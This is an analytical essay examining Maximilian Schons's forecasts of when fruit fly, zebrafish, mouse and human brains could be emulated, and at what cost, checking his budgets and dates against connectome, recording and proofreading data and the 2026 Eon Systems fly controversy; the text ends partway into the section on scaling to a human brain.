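# Maximilian Schons's estimates of when fly, mouse and human brains could be emulated, and at what cost

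## What Schons forecasts, and what would count as success

Brain emulation means running a brain on a computer by reproducing its neurons, the connections between them and the signals they exchange. Neuroscientists have built early models of the brains of worms, fish and flies, and of parts of the mouse brain, though no model yet behaves like the animal it copies. Maximilian Schons has estimated when better models could be built for brains of increasing size, and what each would cost.

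Schons is a physician who was chief medical officer of the biotech start-up Alvea and founded a consultancy in 2024, according to the consultancy's site, *Technical Consulting & Program Management*. Schons and Isaak Freeman, a doctoral student at MIT, began the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 in November 2024. Schons's project page, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describes how it grew from an article into a 175-page survey with five authors.

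The dates for mouse and human brains come from two pieces that Schons wrote alone, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (October 2025) and *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay that Asimov Press published in January 2026. The essay also gives the total cost of emulating each.

| Brain | Neurons | Optimistic date | Cost | Conservative date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | about 140,000 (fly) or 100,000 (fish) | 2029–2034 | about $100 million | none given | someone funds a dedicated project |
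| Mouse | about 70 million | 2030s (essay); mid-2030s (guide) | about $1 billion, perhaps ten times more | ten years later (essay); mid-2040s to mid-2050s (guide) | success with a small brain; generous funding |
| Human | about 86 billion | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars, perhaps ten times more | late 2060s to late 2090s | success with a small brain; generous funding |

Schons forecasts a fly or fish brain emulation in "three to eight years", which is 2029 to 2034 if counted from January 2026. The start date is unclear, however. In the essay the years run from publication, but in the guide they seem more like the length of a funded project, in which case each year without a funder delays the dates by a year. For the mouse, the essay gives a vaguer date than the guide and allows ten years for delay, where the guide allows ten to twenty. Schons does not explain the change.

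Schons's optimistic column assumes "no major hiccups". He attaches no probability to it, and allows for its dates slipping later but not for their coming earlier. His "late 2040s" for a human brain is therefore the early end of a range that runs to the 2090s, not a central estimate.

More people support the small-brain estimate than the others. The report's official summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), puts such models "within the decade" at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) repeats the estimate of three to eight years, but the institute employs Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote the report, so its agreement is hardly independent. For the human brain, the same article gives only "a few decades away". The specific mouse and human dates are Schons's own, and he introduces them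 in the essay with the words "I would hazard".

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its central distinction, between simulation and emulation, from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which was the field's reference document for years. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail.

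Sandberg and Bostrom also give the idea in symbols. Let a brain have an internal state x, which changes over time under inputs I and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

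Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. On this view, today's chatbots are simulations, however well they do on tests of reasoning.

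### Recording, mapping and modelling

Copying the inner workings of a brain requires data from inside it, which researchers collect in two ways. While the animal is alive, they record its neurons firing, using implanted electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. After it dies, they map the wiring by cutting the brain into ultra-thin slices, photographing each slice under an electron microscope, and using software to trace every neuron through the stack of images. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and the connections between them.

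The tracing software sometimes mistakenly splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two neurons into one. People then have to find and fix these errors, which is called proofreading. This is the most labour-intensive part of the job, and Schons estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

Modelling comes last. Each digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a connection or the time the cell needs to recover after firing. The connectome determines which neurons feed into which, and modellers use the recordings to set the numbers. They then test the model against recordings they held back from the fitting. This works best with an aligned dataset, meaning recordings and a connectome from the same animal. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have been assembling one from a larval zebrafish.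 They recorded about 70,000 of its neurons during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same brain.

Schons thinks the shortage of such data holds the field back far more than any shortage of computing power. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and its wiring diagram came out in 1986, yet no one has built a convincing digital worm.

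### How much detail is enough

The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" could mean many things, so Schons uses a working standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires seven features. The five-author report uses a weaker standard, "minimal brain emulation", which its web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, explains in plain language.

| Feature | Faithful emulation | Minimal brain emulation |
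|---|---|---|
| Wiring | verified diagram of all neurons | accurate connectome, covering nearly all neurons |
| Cell types | diverse, including cells other than neurons | diverse |
| Neuron model | detailed, with multiple compartments | point neurons are enough |
| Changes in wiring | full growth and pruning of connections | not on the list |
| Neuromodulation | interacting systems with feedback | not on the list |
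| Timing | milliseconds | the timescale of neurons firing |
| Body | a virtual body | not on the list |

A point neuron models the whole cell as one unit that adds up its inputs and fires. A multi-compartment neuron models the cell as segments, each with its own electrical state. In neuromodulation, slower chemical messengers such as dopamine and serotonin change how neurons respond to other signals.

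Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of detail has eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. The minimal standard is roughly level 4, a network of spiking neurons. Schons places faithful emulation between levels 5 and 7. Level 5 adds the electrical state of the cell membrane, level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, and level 7 adds protein concentrations and gene activity. When Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at their 2007 workshop, the consensus was levels 4 to 6, but two participants thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

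The choice of level can change the forecast date by decades. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain. They did this separately for the supercomputer trend of the time and the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
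|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, membrane state | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolites | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7, proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |

Going from level 4 to level 7 multiplies the computation by a hundred million and delays the projected date by 29 years on one trend and 51 on the other. Even within Schons's range of levels 5 to 7, the gap is 15 to 25 years. These projections are old and cover only hardware, so they should not be read as current forecasts. More detailed emulations also need more data. Schons concedes that modellers might need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron rather than the few they had hoped for.

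The report's hardware figures are also somewhat inconsistent with the faithful standard. Zanichelli and colleagues put a human-scale model at about 10¹⁹ operations per second, a thousandth of what Sandberg and Bostrom assign to level 5. Much of the difference probably comes from how the neurons are modelled. The report's computing estimates use one or five compartments per neuron, while the 2008 figures imply about 10,000. A model that used only the computing power the report estimates would be closer to level 4 than to the band where Schons places faithful emulation.

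These documents use "faithful" in two senses. Schons defines it by a list of seven features, while Zanichelli and colleagues use it as a measure of how closely a model's predictions match the real brain, and they stress that meeting their minimal standard doesn't show how close the match is. A model could have all seven of Schons's features and still behave wrongly. The guide mentions a test of behaviour, the "embodied Turing test", which a model passes when nobody can tell its virtual body's movements from a recording of the real animal, but this test is not among the seven features. The essay estimates the cost of the first "convincing" mouse emulation without defining "convincing". My reading would be circular if it assumed the two standards were equal.

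The date for human brain emulation is the same in both pieces, which suggests that Schons has one target in mind. But a reader checking the forecast in 2049 would have to decide what "convincing" meant.

A dispute in March 2026 showed why the criteria for success matter. Eon Systems, a start-up, connected an existing model of the fly brain to an existing virtual body, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The brain model came from a 2024 paper led by Philip Shiu, who is also an author of the State of Brain Emulation report and holds equity in Eon. It has just over 127,000 simplified neurons, about 91 percent of the 139,255 in the fly connectome. That meets the 90 percent threshold for a "whole brain" in the report's preprint, but not the 95 percent threshold in the web summary. The model also falls well short of Schons's seven features, because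 its neurons are simple units on a fixed wiring map.

The fly in Eon's video walked, groomed and fed, but this is weak evidence about the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains that the virtual body came with trained controllers for walking and grooming, and the brain model only selected among them. A short script of rules would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that a proper test would compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, and adds that the field has no agreed criteria for success. Depending on the standard, the first fly emulation arrived in 2026, is due between 2029 and 2034, or is decades away. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that fly neuroscientists commonly thought a true upload was decades away.

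### What the dates take for granted

The mouse and human estimates hold only if researchers first emulate a small brain. Schons wants to learn from a fly or fish emulation which biological details matter and how much data a model needs. Without those answers, nobody could plan the mouse project sensibly. If the small-brain emulation is finished at the end of its window, in 2034, almost no time will remain before the guide's mid-2030s date for the mouse.

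Schons also assumes generous funding at every step. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, spread over many small grants. By his estimate, one mouse emulation would cost as much as two years of that spending.

Finally, the forecasts are for generic brains. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of a species from one that reproduces a particular individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because no single animal can supply enough data and modellers will have to pool recordings and scans from many. The human emulation he forecasts for the late 2040s would therefore not reproduce any particular person, and it could not pass the diary test because it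 would have no childhood to remember. Schons considers copying a specific person a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it.

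## The first step: a worm, fly or larval fish for about $100 million

Schons puts a brain of fewer than a million neurons first because researchers could hope to record nearly all of it and then map the wiring of the same animal. In any brain larger than about a cubic millimetre, they will have to rely on partial recordings. He thinks success will come "most likely in zebrafish". He bases his estimate of three to eight years on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends, but shows no calculation for it.

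The larval zebrafish's brain activity is easier to record than the fruit fly's, but the fly has complete wiring diagrams. The fish is transparent, so microscopes can follow 70 to 80 percent of its neurons at once, though only about once a second and often only if the fish can't move. The fly's neurons are tiny and tightly packed, and the best single-cell recording that Schons found captured about 1,500 of them, or 1 percent. A newer method images nearly the whole fly brain 28 times a second, but too coarsely to distinguish individual cells. Another candidate is *Danionella cerebrum*, a small fish whose brain stays visible in adulthood. The Janelia Research Campus is already developing a research platform around it, according to Bahramani's *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe* (2026).

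### The trouble with the worm

*C. elegans* seems the obvious place to start because it has so few neurons. It is also the sceptics' favourite example. A wiring diagram from 1986 has not led to a convincing digital worm, so they doubt that emulating a brain several hundred times larger would go any better.

Schons replies that the worm is harder to record than its size suggests. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second, and bends its body into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. He says the best recordings capture about half the neurons in worms that cannot move, and less than a third in worms that can. The second figure looks too low, because Zanichelli and colleagues describe 16-minute recordings of about 60 freely moving worms that captured around 150 head neurons, or half the nervous system. So the difficulty of recording a moving worm can't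 be the whole explanation.

The five-author report gives other, stronger reasons. The 1986 wiring diagram was a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male. Few worm neurons seem to fire the sharp electrical spikes that standard digital neurons reproduce. Researchers also activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. Activity often spread differently from predictions based on the diagram, because chemicals carried signals outside the synapses. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, also relied on data from other scientists and had no say in what they measured next.

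All this strengthens the case for the fish more than for the fly. If patchy recordings explain why there is no digital worm yet, a fly with 1 percent coverage should be even further off. Chemical signals outside the wiring could be a problem in either animal. A sceptic could also fairly ask to see a worm first, because it would be a much cheaper test. In the report's summary, Zanichelli and colleagues list an "end-to-end proposal" for the worm in the $10 million class, but only as a project idea. Schons gives no separate date for the worm.

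### What $100 million would buy

Schons breaks down the cost of an insect brain emulation in the guide. The budget covers brains of up to a million neurons.

| Item | Cost | Feature it serves |
|---|---|---|
| First connectome with molecular labels | $1 million | wiring, cell types |
| 50 whole-brain recordings over three years, with experiments that switch neurons on or off | $25 million | neuron models, millisecond timing |
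| Connectomes of those 50 animals | $50 million | neuron models, millisecond timing |
| Virtual body and neuromodulation experiments | $10 million | body |
| Growth and pruning of connections | ? | changes in wiring |
| Interacting modulatory systems | ? | neuromodulation |
| Computer hardware | negligible | |
| Buffer | $15 million | |
| **Total** | **about $100 million** | |

The priced lines add up to $101 million, but two of the seven features that Schons requires have a question mark instead of a price. He expects the recordings and molecular labels to cover part of the work on both, and says that further experiments "of unknown scope" are likely to be necessary. The $100 million is therefore a minimum. The summary's "low $100Ms" is safer, and the guide itself gives "$100M or more" at one point. The number of animals could also explain some of the difference, since the guide mentions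 data from 50 to 100 individuals but prices only 50. Doubling the recordings and connectomes would bring the total to about $190 million.

The connectome budget depends on a large fall in costs. Schons allows $1 million per brain, or about $10 per neuron for a larval fish and $7 for a fly. Recent projects have cost about $100 per neuron for the fish and $214 for the fly, so fifty connectomes at those prices would cost roughly $500 million for fish or $1.5 billion for flies. Proofreading alone would exceed the budget. The first fly connectome took 33 person-years of proofreading, or about $3.3 million per brain at $50 an hour, a rate Schons uses elsewhere in the guide. The $1 million is enough only if software takes over most of this work. If that happens, it may be more than enough, since Schons then expects additional fly-sized connectomes to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

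I worry more about the recordings. Schons writes that with this budget, current technologies can produce "nearly ideal whole-brain datasets". Yet Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons among them, found that nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once, and the budget doesn't include money for developing better microscopes. Researchers are closer with the fish. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond to a cell's electrical state, is approaching tens of thousands of its neurons at speeds fast enough to catch spikes, though only for short periods. For the fly, coverage would have to rise about a hundredfold. Three years of recording would also take up all of the shortest forecast, leaving no time to fit and test a model.

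### The fly model and the zebrafish recordings

The field does have a working model of the fly brain, the one by Shiu and colleagues that Eon Systems later used. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, shows how little went into it besides the wiring. All its point neurons have the same threshold, time constant and delay. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w(i, j) = c × A(i, j)

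where A(i, j) is the number of synapses between the two cells, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory, and c is a single constant for the entire brain, which the team set by trial and error.

The team then activated the sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced a grooming response. That is impressive for a model with almost no adjustable numbers, and it suggests that a fly's wiring determines much of what its brain does. But feeding and grooming are stereotyped responses, so they make a favourable test, and the model doesn't learn, fly or court. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silent, so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response.

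The best starting point for the zebrafish is the aligned dataset from Harvard, Janelia and Google. It has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the teams needed hundreds of attempts to record and scan a single fish. Schons budgets $1.5 million per animal for recording and scanning. Repeats should be much cheaper, but they would have to be nearly seven times cheaper to fit his budget.

In 2025 the collaboration turned the recordings into a public test called ZAPBench, in which a program is given past activity and must predict what each neuron does next. A program could do well by learning statistical patterns without copying any of the brain's internal workings, so a high score would not show that it emulates the brain. The test should become more useful once modellers have the same fish's wiring diagram, because they can then check whether using it improves the predictions.

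### What 2026 added

Schons expected the full zebrafish connectome in 2026. Janelia promised a "relatively complete" snapshot by the end of July on the project's web page, *Fish Fire&Wire*. On 3 September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) reported in *A connectomics milestone* that a preliminary version was out, but described the fully proofread map as "upcoming". Annotators are spending about 35 person-years on proofreading, slightly more than the first fly brain took, so this project did not yet have the automation that Schons's budget needs.

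*Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) reports that the team can match activity to wiring for a majority of the fish's neurons. The recordings cover several tasks, such as swimming towards light and giving up when swimming has no effect. "A majority" may be less than the usual figure of 70 to 80 percent. The draft map has about 140,000 neurons, so the 70,000 or so recorded cells would be half, unless many mapped cells lie outside the region the microscope covered. Outside groups that use the data must agree not to submit papers or preprints before December 2027, which leaves little time for published tests before the forecast's earliest date of 2029.

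Harvard University has released a second zebrafish dataset, Fish1, from a different animal. It combines wiring with molecular labels that mark 26,915 of 187,053 cell bodies as excitatory and 14,510 as inhibitory. The first dataset combines wiring with activity instead. Schons wants wiring, activity and labels from each of fifty animals.

The fly's wiring diagram also grew. Januszewski and Jain describe a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Another map, of how a fly's central nervous system interacts with its body, came out in *Nature* in June, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. About 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands from the brain into leg movements, so modellers could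 now try to drive a virtual body through it.

Eon Systems' demonstration in March had no nerve cord. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it worked. Every 15 milliseconds, the program feeds sensory events into Shiu's brain model, reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands to the body, and passes the result to the body's trained controllers. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the program uses just two types to steer and another to set the forward speed. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. The visual activity in the video was "decorative", meaning it had little influence on what the fly did.

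Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduces the original announcement, which instead described the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's advisers, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

The sharpest response came from Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington, which connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says that any random network might produce a walking fly in a set-up like Eon's. The comparison isn't exact, because Brunton's team trained a network to translate between brain and body, while Eon says it set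 those links by hand. But the experiment shows that lifelike walking isn't evidence of a lifelike brain. A good control would be to scramble the fly's wiring and see whether the behaviour survives, and Eon describes no such test. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, accepts that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The table sets Eon's model, and the data from the Fish Fire&Wire zebrafish, against Schons's seven features.

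| Feature | Eon's fly | What the zebrafish data offers |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | proofread brain map, no nerve cord | draft map, proofreading unfinished |
| Cell types | mostly excitatory or inhibitory, inferred by software | cell typing under way; support cells visible |
| Neuron model | single units | full cell shapes, from which modellers could build compartments |
| Changes in wiring | largely missing | one fish at one moment |
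| Neuromodulation | largely missing | no direct measurements |
| Timing | brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds | about one image per second |
| Body | yes, with pre-trained controllers | sense organs and muscle connections mapped, no virtual body |

Eon's fly clearly has one of the seven, the body, and most of another, the wiring. The zebrafish data matters more to Schons's forecast than Eon's fly does, because he says the field lacks data. The new fly maps prompted many hobby projects in September, including a virtual fly that played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault found that most of the projects with public code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and he says that getting such a loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

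### What a small brain could teach

With a complete dataset from a small brain, researchers could test which details and how much data a mouse model would need. They would train a model on everything, then withhold some of the recordings or labels and measure how much worse it performed. The same method would test structure-to-function prediction, on which the mouse estimate depends. Schons also expects the result to set an upper limit on how well models of larger brains can perform, since nobody is likely to get such complete data from a larger animal. If a fish model failed even with complete data, a mouse model built from partial recordings would have little chance of working.

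It is uncertain how well the lessons would carry over. Schons points out that many properties of neurons and synapses are similar across species. But Mineault notes that fly brains are wired much like one another and that this wiring drives what they do, whereas learning shapes much of the function of mammalian cortex. A successful fly emulation could therefore make wiring alone seem closer to sufficient for a mouse than it is. This is a good reason to prefer the fish, which is at least a vertebrate. It also makes the missing price for plasticity a bigger problem, because a project that spent too little on plasticity could succeed with a fly without showing the mouse team how to handle it.

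### The case for a central facility

Schons thinks academic labs are badly suited to this work. Recording, scanning and modelling require different skills, and few labs are good at all three. The projects are also small compared with the Human Genome Project, which involved thousands of scientists. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors, and the consortium behind the first fly connectome lists about 300. He proposes a "brain fab", a single site that would record, scan, process and model brains on an industrial scale, much as chip factories run many electron microscopes side by side.

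The argument is strongest when the work has to be repeated on many animals. Three institutions working together produced the best zebrafish dataset, so collaboration can deliver one animal, but delivering fifty in three years is closer to manufacturing. Yet the insect budget doesn't list a building, even though Schons says his estimates generally assume centralised efforts. The report's summary lists a prototype facility separately, at $100 million or more, and a full one at $1 billion or more. If the project had to build its own prototype facility, the first step could cost twice as much.

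A smaller alternative would be a focused research organisation, a non-profit team of 10 to 30 people that works towards a fixed technical goal for about five years. Schons would also spend up to $5 million over two to five years on field-building, such as tracking progress in public and attracting researchers and funders. Metrics and benchmarks for brain emulation are among the most useful work, and the summary puts them in its lowest cost class, at around $100,000. They might have prevented the argument over Eon's fly. Eon says it is now drafting its own framework for judging how faithful an emulation is.

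## From mouse to human: how the dates and costs are derived

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, in about 10,000 times the volume. Schons doesn't itemise his $1 billion estimate for emulating a mouse brain, so readers have to piece it together from what he writes about wiring, recording and computing. The projected cost of mapping the wiring has fallen sharply since 2023. Methods for recording neural activity have improved less, and Schons's date for the mouse depends on a substitute for recording that researchers have barely tested.

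### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons's account of the estimate, 20 microscopes would run in parallel for five years and produce about 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the whole job could take 17 years. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, also includes the estimate's figure for the step between imaging and proofreading, about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by software. Payne puts proofreading at more than 95 percent of the total, but these figures imply 86 to 95 percent.

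In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program meant to reduce the cost of proofreading. It divides the images into fragments of neurons, proposes ways to join them, and scores how much each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. It learned what real neurons look like from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested it on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. They calculate that people could use it to proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed.

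Dividing the Wellcome range of $7–21 billion by 84 gives about $80–250 million, roughly the cost of imaging. A more direct calculation gives a higher figure. At Schons's new speed of 67,200 cubic microns an hour, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours of work, or $370 million at $50 an hour. The Wellcome range gives a lower figure because, at the old speed of 800 cubic microns an hour, it implies wages of only $11 to $34 an hour. The $7–21 billion may also be too low, since Schons puts proofreading for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron today, which would be $70 billion for a mouse.

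The qualifier "up to" is also important. Even an error rate of 0.001 percent per slice would leave ten errors in a one-centimetre axon, which crosses a million slices that are 10 nanometres thick. Automation has also saved much less in practice so far. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a different program that joined 200,000 stray fragments in the map of a male fly's nervous system. This saved about four person-years of work on a type of project that usually takes 50 to 100.

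Even if the 84-fold gain holds, proofreading would take 7.4 million hours, or about 740 people working for five years. Schons estimates that proofreading would have to become 500 times faster to keep pace with imaging. He therefore makes neuron tracing without human labour a separate milestone, costing $5–50 million over three to five years. Part of the money would pay people to proofread the neurons that software finds hardest to trace, to produce training data. Proofreading a thousand of these neurons at 50 hours each would cost $2.5 million.

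### Barcodes for neurons

E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, relies on expansion microscopy, in which researchers embed brain tissue in a gel and swell it until ordinary light microscopes can resolve details that once required electron microscopes. The swollen tissue also takes up coloured labels for particular proteins, which electron microscopes can't show.

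*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in the mouse hippocampus. The team injected viruses carrying 18 protein tags, and each neuron took up a random few, usually three to six, which together work as a barcode. They read the barcodes by staining, photographing and washing the tissue seven times. Software then used the barcodes to tell apart neurons that touch and to rejoin pieces of the same neuron across gaps in the images. With the barcodes, it could follow a labelled neuron eight times further before making a mistake.

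The pilot produced about 100,000 different barcodes, so some 700 neurons in a whole mouse brain would share each one. This causes confusion only when the neurons are neighbours, and every added tag doubles the possible combinations. The pilot's small volume is a bigger problem. It covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one 50,000th of a mouse brain, and traced only neurons that had taken up the tags. In 2024 Payne planned to increase the volume about tenfold each year and predicted a mouse connectome within five years, by the end of 2029. Growth at that rate from the October 2025 pilot would reach a whole brain in mid-2030.

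### Several prices and several dates

Schons's essay opens with a mouse connectome for $100 million in about five years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* lists both figures as E11 Bio's target. The guide's budget is higher, at $150–250 million for equipment and other up-front costs plus $30–90 million for each brain. From this, Schons gets $200–300 million for the first connectome and $50–75 million for each later one. He adds that optimistic settings could halve the budget, so the $100 million is best read as the low end of his range.

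Others expect a longer wait. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* puts a mouse connectome 10 to 15 years away. America's National Institutes of Health (NIH) is spending $150 million on BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme of 11 projects. Google Research is contributing to one that will map 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* says only that the programme "will take many years".

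| Estimate | Cost of a first mouse connectome | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7–21 billion, plus imaging and tracing | up to 17 years |
| E11 Bio | $100 million | five years |
| Schons, guide | $200–300 million | feasible once proofreading costs fall, perhaps in three to six years |
| BRAIN CONNECTS | none given | infrastructure for a full map by 2033 |
| McGovern Institute | none given | 10 to 15 years |

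If the McGovern Institute's figure is right, the wiring diagram alone would be finished between about 2036 and 2041, after the guide's mid-2030s date for the whole emulation. The largest mouse dataset so far somewhat supports the slower estimate. It covers one cubic millimetre, about a 500th of the brain, and took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*.

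The news of 2026 did little to settle the matter. In September, Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (2026) presented a map of another fly. Davi Bock, whose lab took the 21 million images behind the first fly connectome, has chosen not to pursue another "Mount Everest" connectome. He will instead run smaller comparative projects for researchers who lack the equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

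### The recording gap

Schons wants 200 samples a second from each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons, or 14 billion samples a second. The best optical recordings capture about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million samples a second. Recording capacity would have to grow by a factor of 700, and how long that takes depends on the growth rate assumed.

| Growth in recording capacity | Per decade | Years to close the gap | Date |
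|---|---|---|---|
| Report's summary, since the 1980s | 5-fold | 41 | 2060s |
| Essay's figures for the 1980s and today | 12-fold | 26 | early 2050s |
| Five-author report, since 2008 | 15-fold | 24 | about 2050 |

The essay describes a thousandfold gain over 40 years, but its figures show a 20,000-fold gain, from 1,000 samples a second to 20 million. All three results fall within the 20 to 50 years that Schons gives in the guide. Elsewhere in the guide he is more pessimistic, writing that whole-brain recording in mice may not come until late this century, "if at all". A trend line may be too optimistic here, because light penetrates only a limited distance into brain tissue and current optical methods cover an area a few millimetres wide.

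None of these dates is compatible with a mouse emulation in the 2030s. Schons's forecast therefore assumes that modellers can do without complete recordings.

### Predicting activity from structure

The substitute is structure-to-function prediction. Researchers would record activity in small blocks of brain, map the same blocks in fine detail, and train a machine-learning model to predict the activity from the anatomy. They would then apply the model to the rest of the connectome, where they have no recordings. Schons compares this to speech recognition, where a program trained on enough audio and matching text can transcribe new voices.

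There is little direct evidence that function can be inferred from structure. Schons cites a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, who measured connections electrically in slices of mouse cortex and then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope. They found that the size of a synapse predicted its strength. This is encouraging because a connectome shows the size of every synapse, but predicting the strength of one connection falls far short of predicting the activity of a whole circuit. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, tells the McGovern Institute that early models built on connectomes have had some success in inferring what individual neurons do. However, those models relied on existing knowledge of the circuits, which nobody has for most of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure "an unsolved challenge".

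Schons proposes a test costing $50–100 million and lasting two to ten years. In each mouse, researchers would record two blocks of about one cubic millimetre. One would come from a fixed list of regions, so that they could compare animals, and the other from a different place in each mouse. They would record each block for ten hours at 200 samples a second while the mouse rested, moved, and responded to sights and sounds, and then map it with molecular labels. The million-neuron recordings took samples a tenth as often. The cubic-millimetre project recorded about 75,000 neurons for around two hours, at 6 to 10 images a second.

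Two one-cubic-millimetre blocks for ten hours make 20 "cubic-millimetre-hours" per mouse, so Schons's target of 50 to 500 would take between 3 and 25 mice. He hopes to bring the cost down to $0.5–5 million per cubic millimetre. At two blocks per mouse, 25 mice would then cost between $25 million and $250 million. But he can't say whether a working prototype would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cubic-millimetre-hours. If it needed 10,000, that would take 500 mice and at least $500 million, and the proposed budget would run out before producing a clear answer.

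More data might not be enough either. Many neurons extend for several millimetres, so a block contains only part of each, and much of their input comes from outside the block. A connectome shows the brain at a single instant, so it misses moment-to-moment changes in neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues add that many different settings of a model often fit passive recordings equally well, so researchers would also need to switch neurons on and off and watch what changes. Schons concedes that the approach might "fail entirely" but still considers it the most promising.

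### What the $1 billion has to cover

Part of the $1 billion mouse budget can be reconstructed from the guide. Several connectomes would cost $300–500 million, the structure-to-function test $50–100 million and the proofreading milestone $5–50 million. Together these total $355–650 million, leaving roughly $500 million for everything else. That remainder would buy 100 to 1,000 cubic millimetres of further recorded and mapped blocks if it were all spent on them, but the project would also need a virtual mouse body driven by a brain model, which nobody has built yet. So $1 billion is plausible if most of the hoped-for price cuts happen, but there is little slack if they don't.

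The schedule has less slack than the budget. The small-brain emulation leaves little time before the mid-2030s, and the structure-to-function test could run until 2036. To meet a mid-2030s date, both would have to finish early, and a team would have to be mapping mouse brains before they were done. The essay's broader estimate of the "2030s" is easier to defend.

### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. At a constant price per neuron, if a mouse emulation cost $1 billion, a human one would cost $1.2 trillion. Schons forecasts tens of billions of dollars. He doesn't show how he derives the lower figure, so the following is an independent check.

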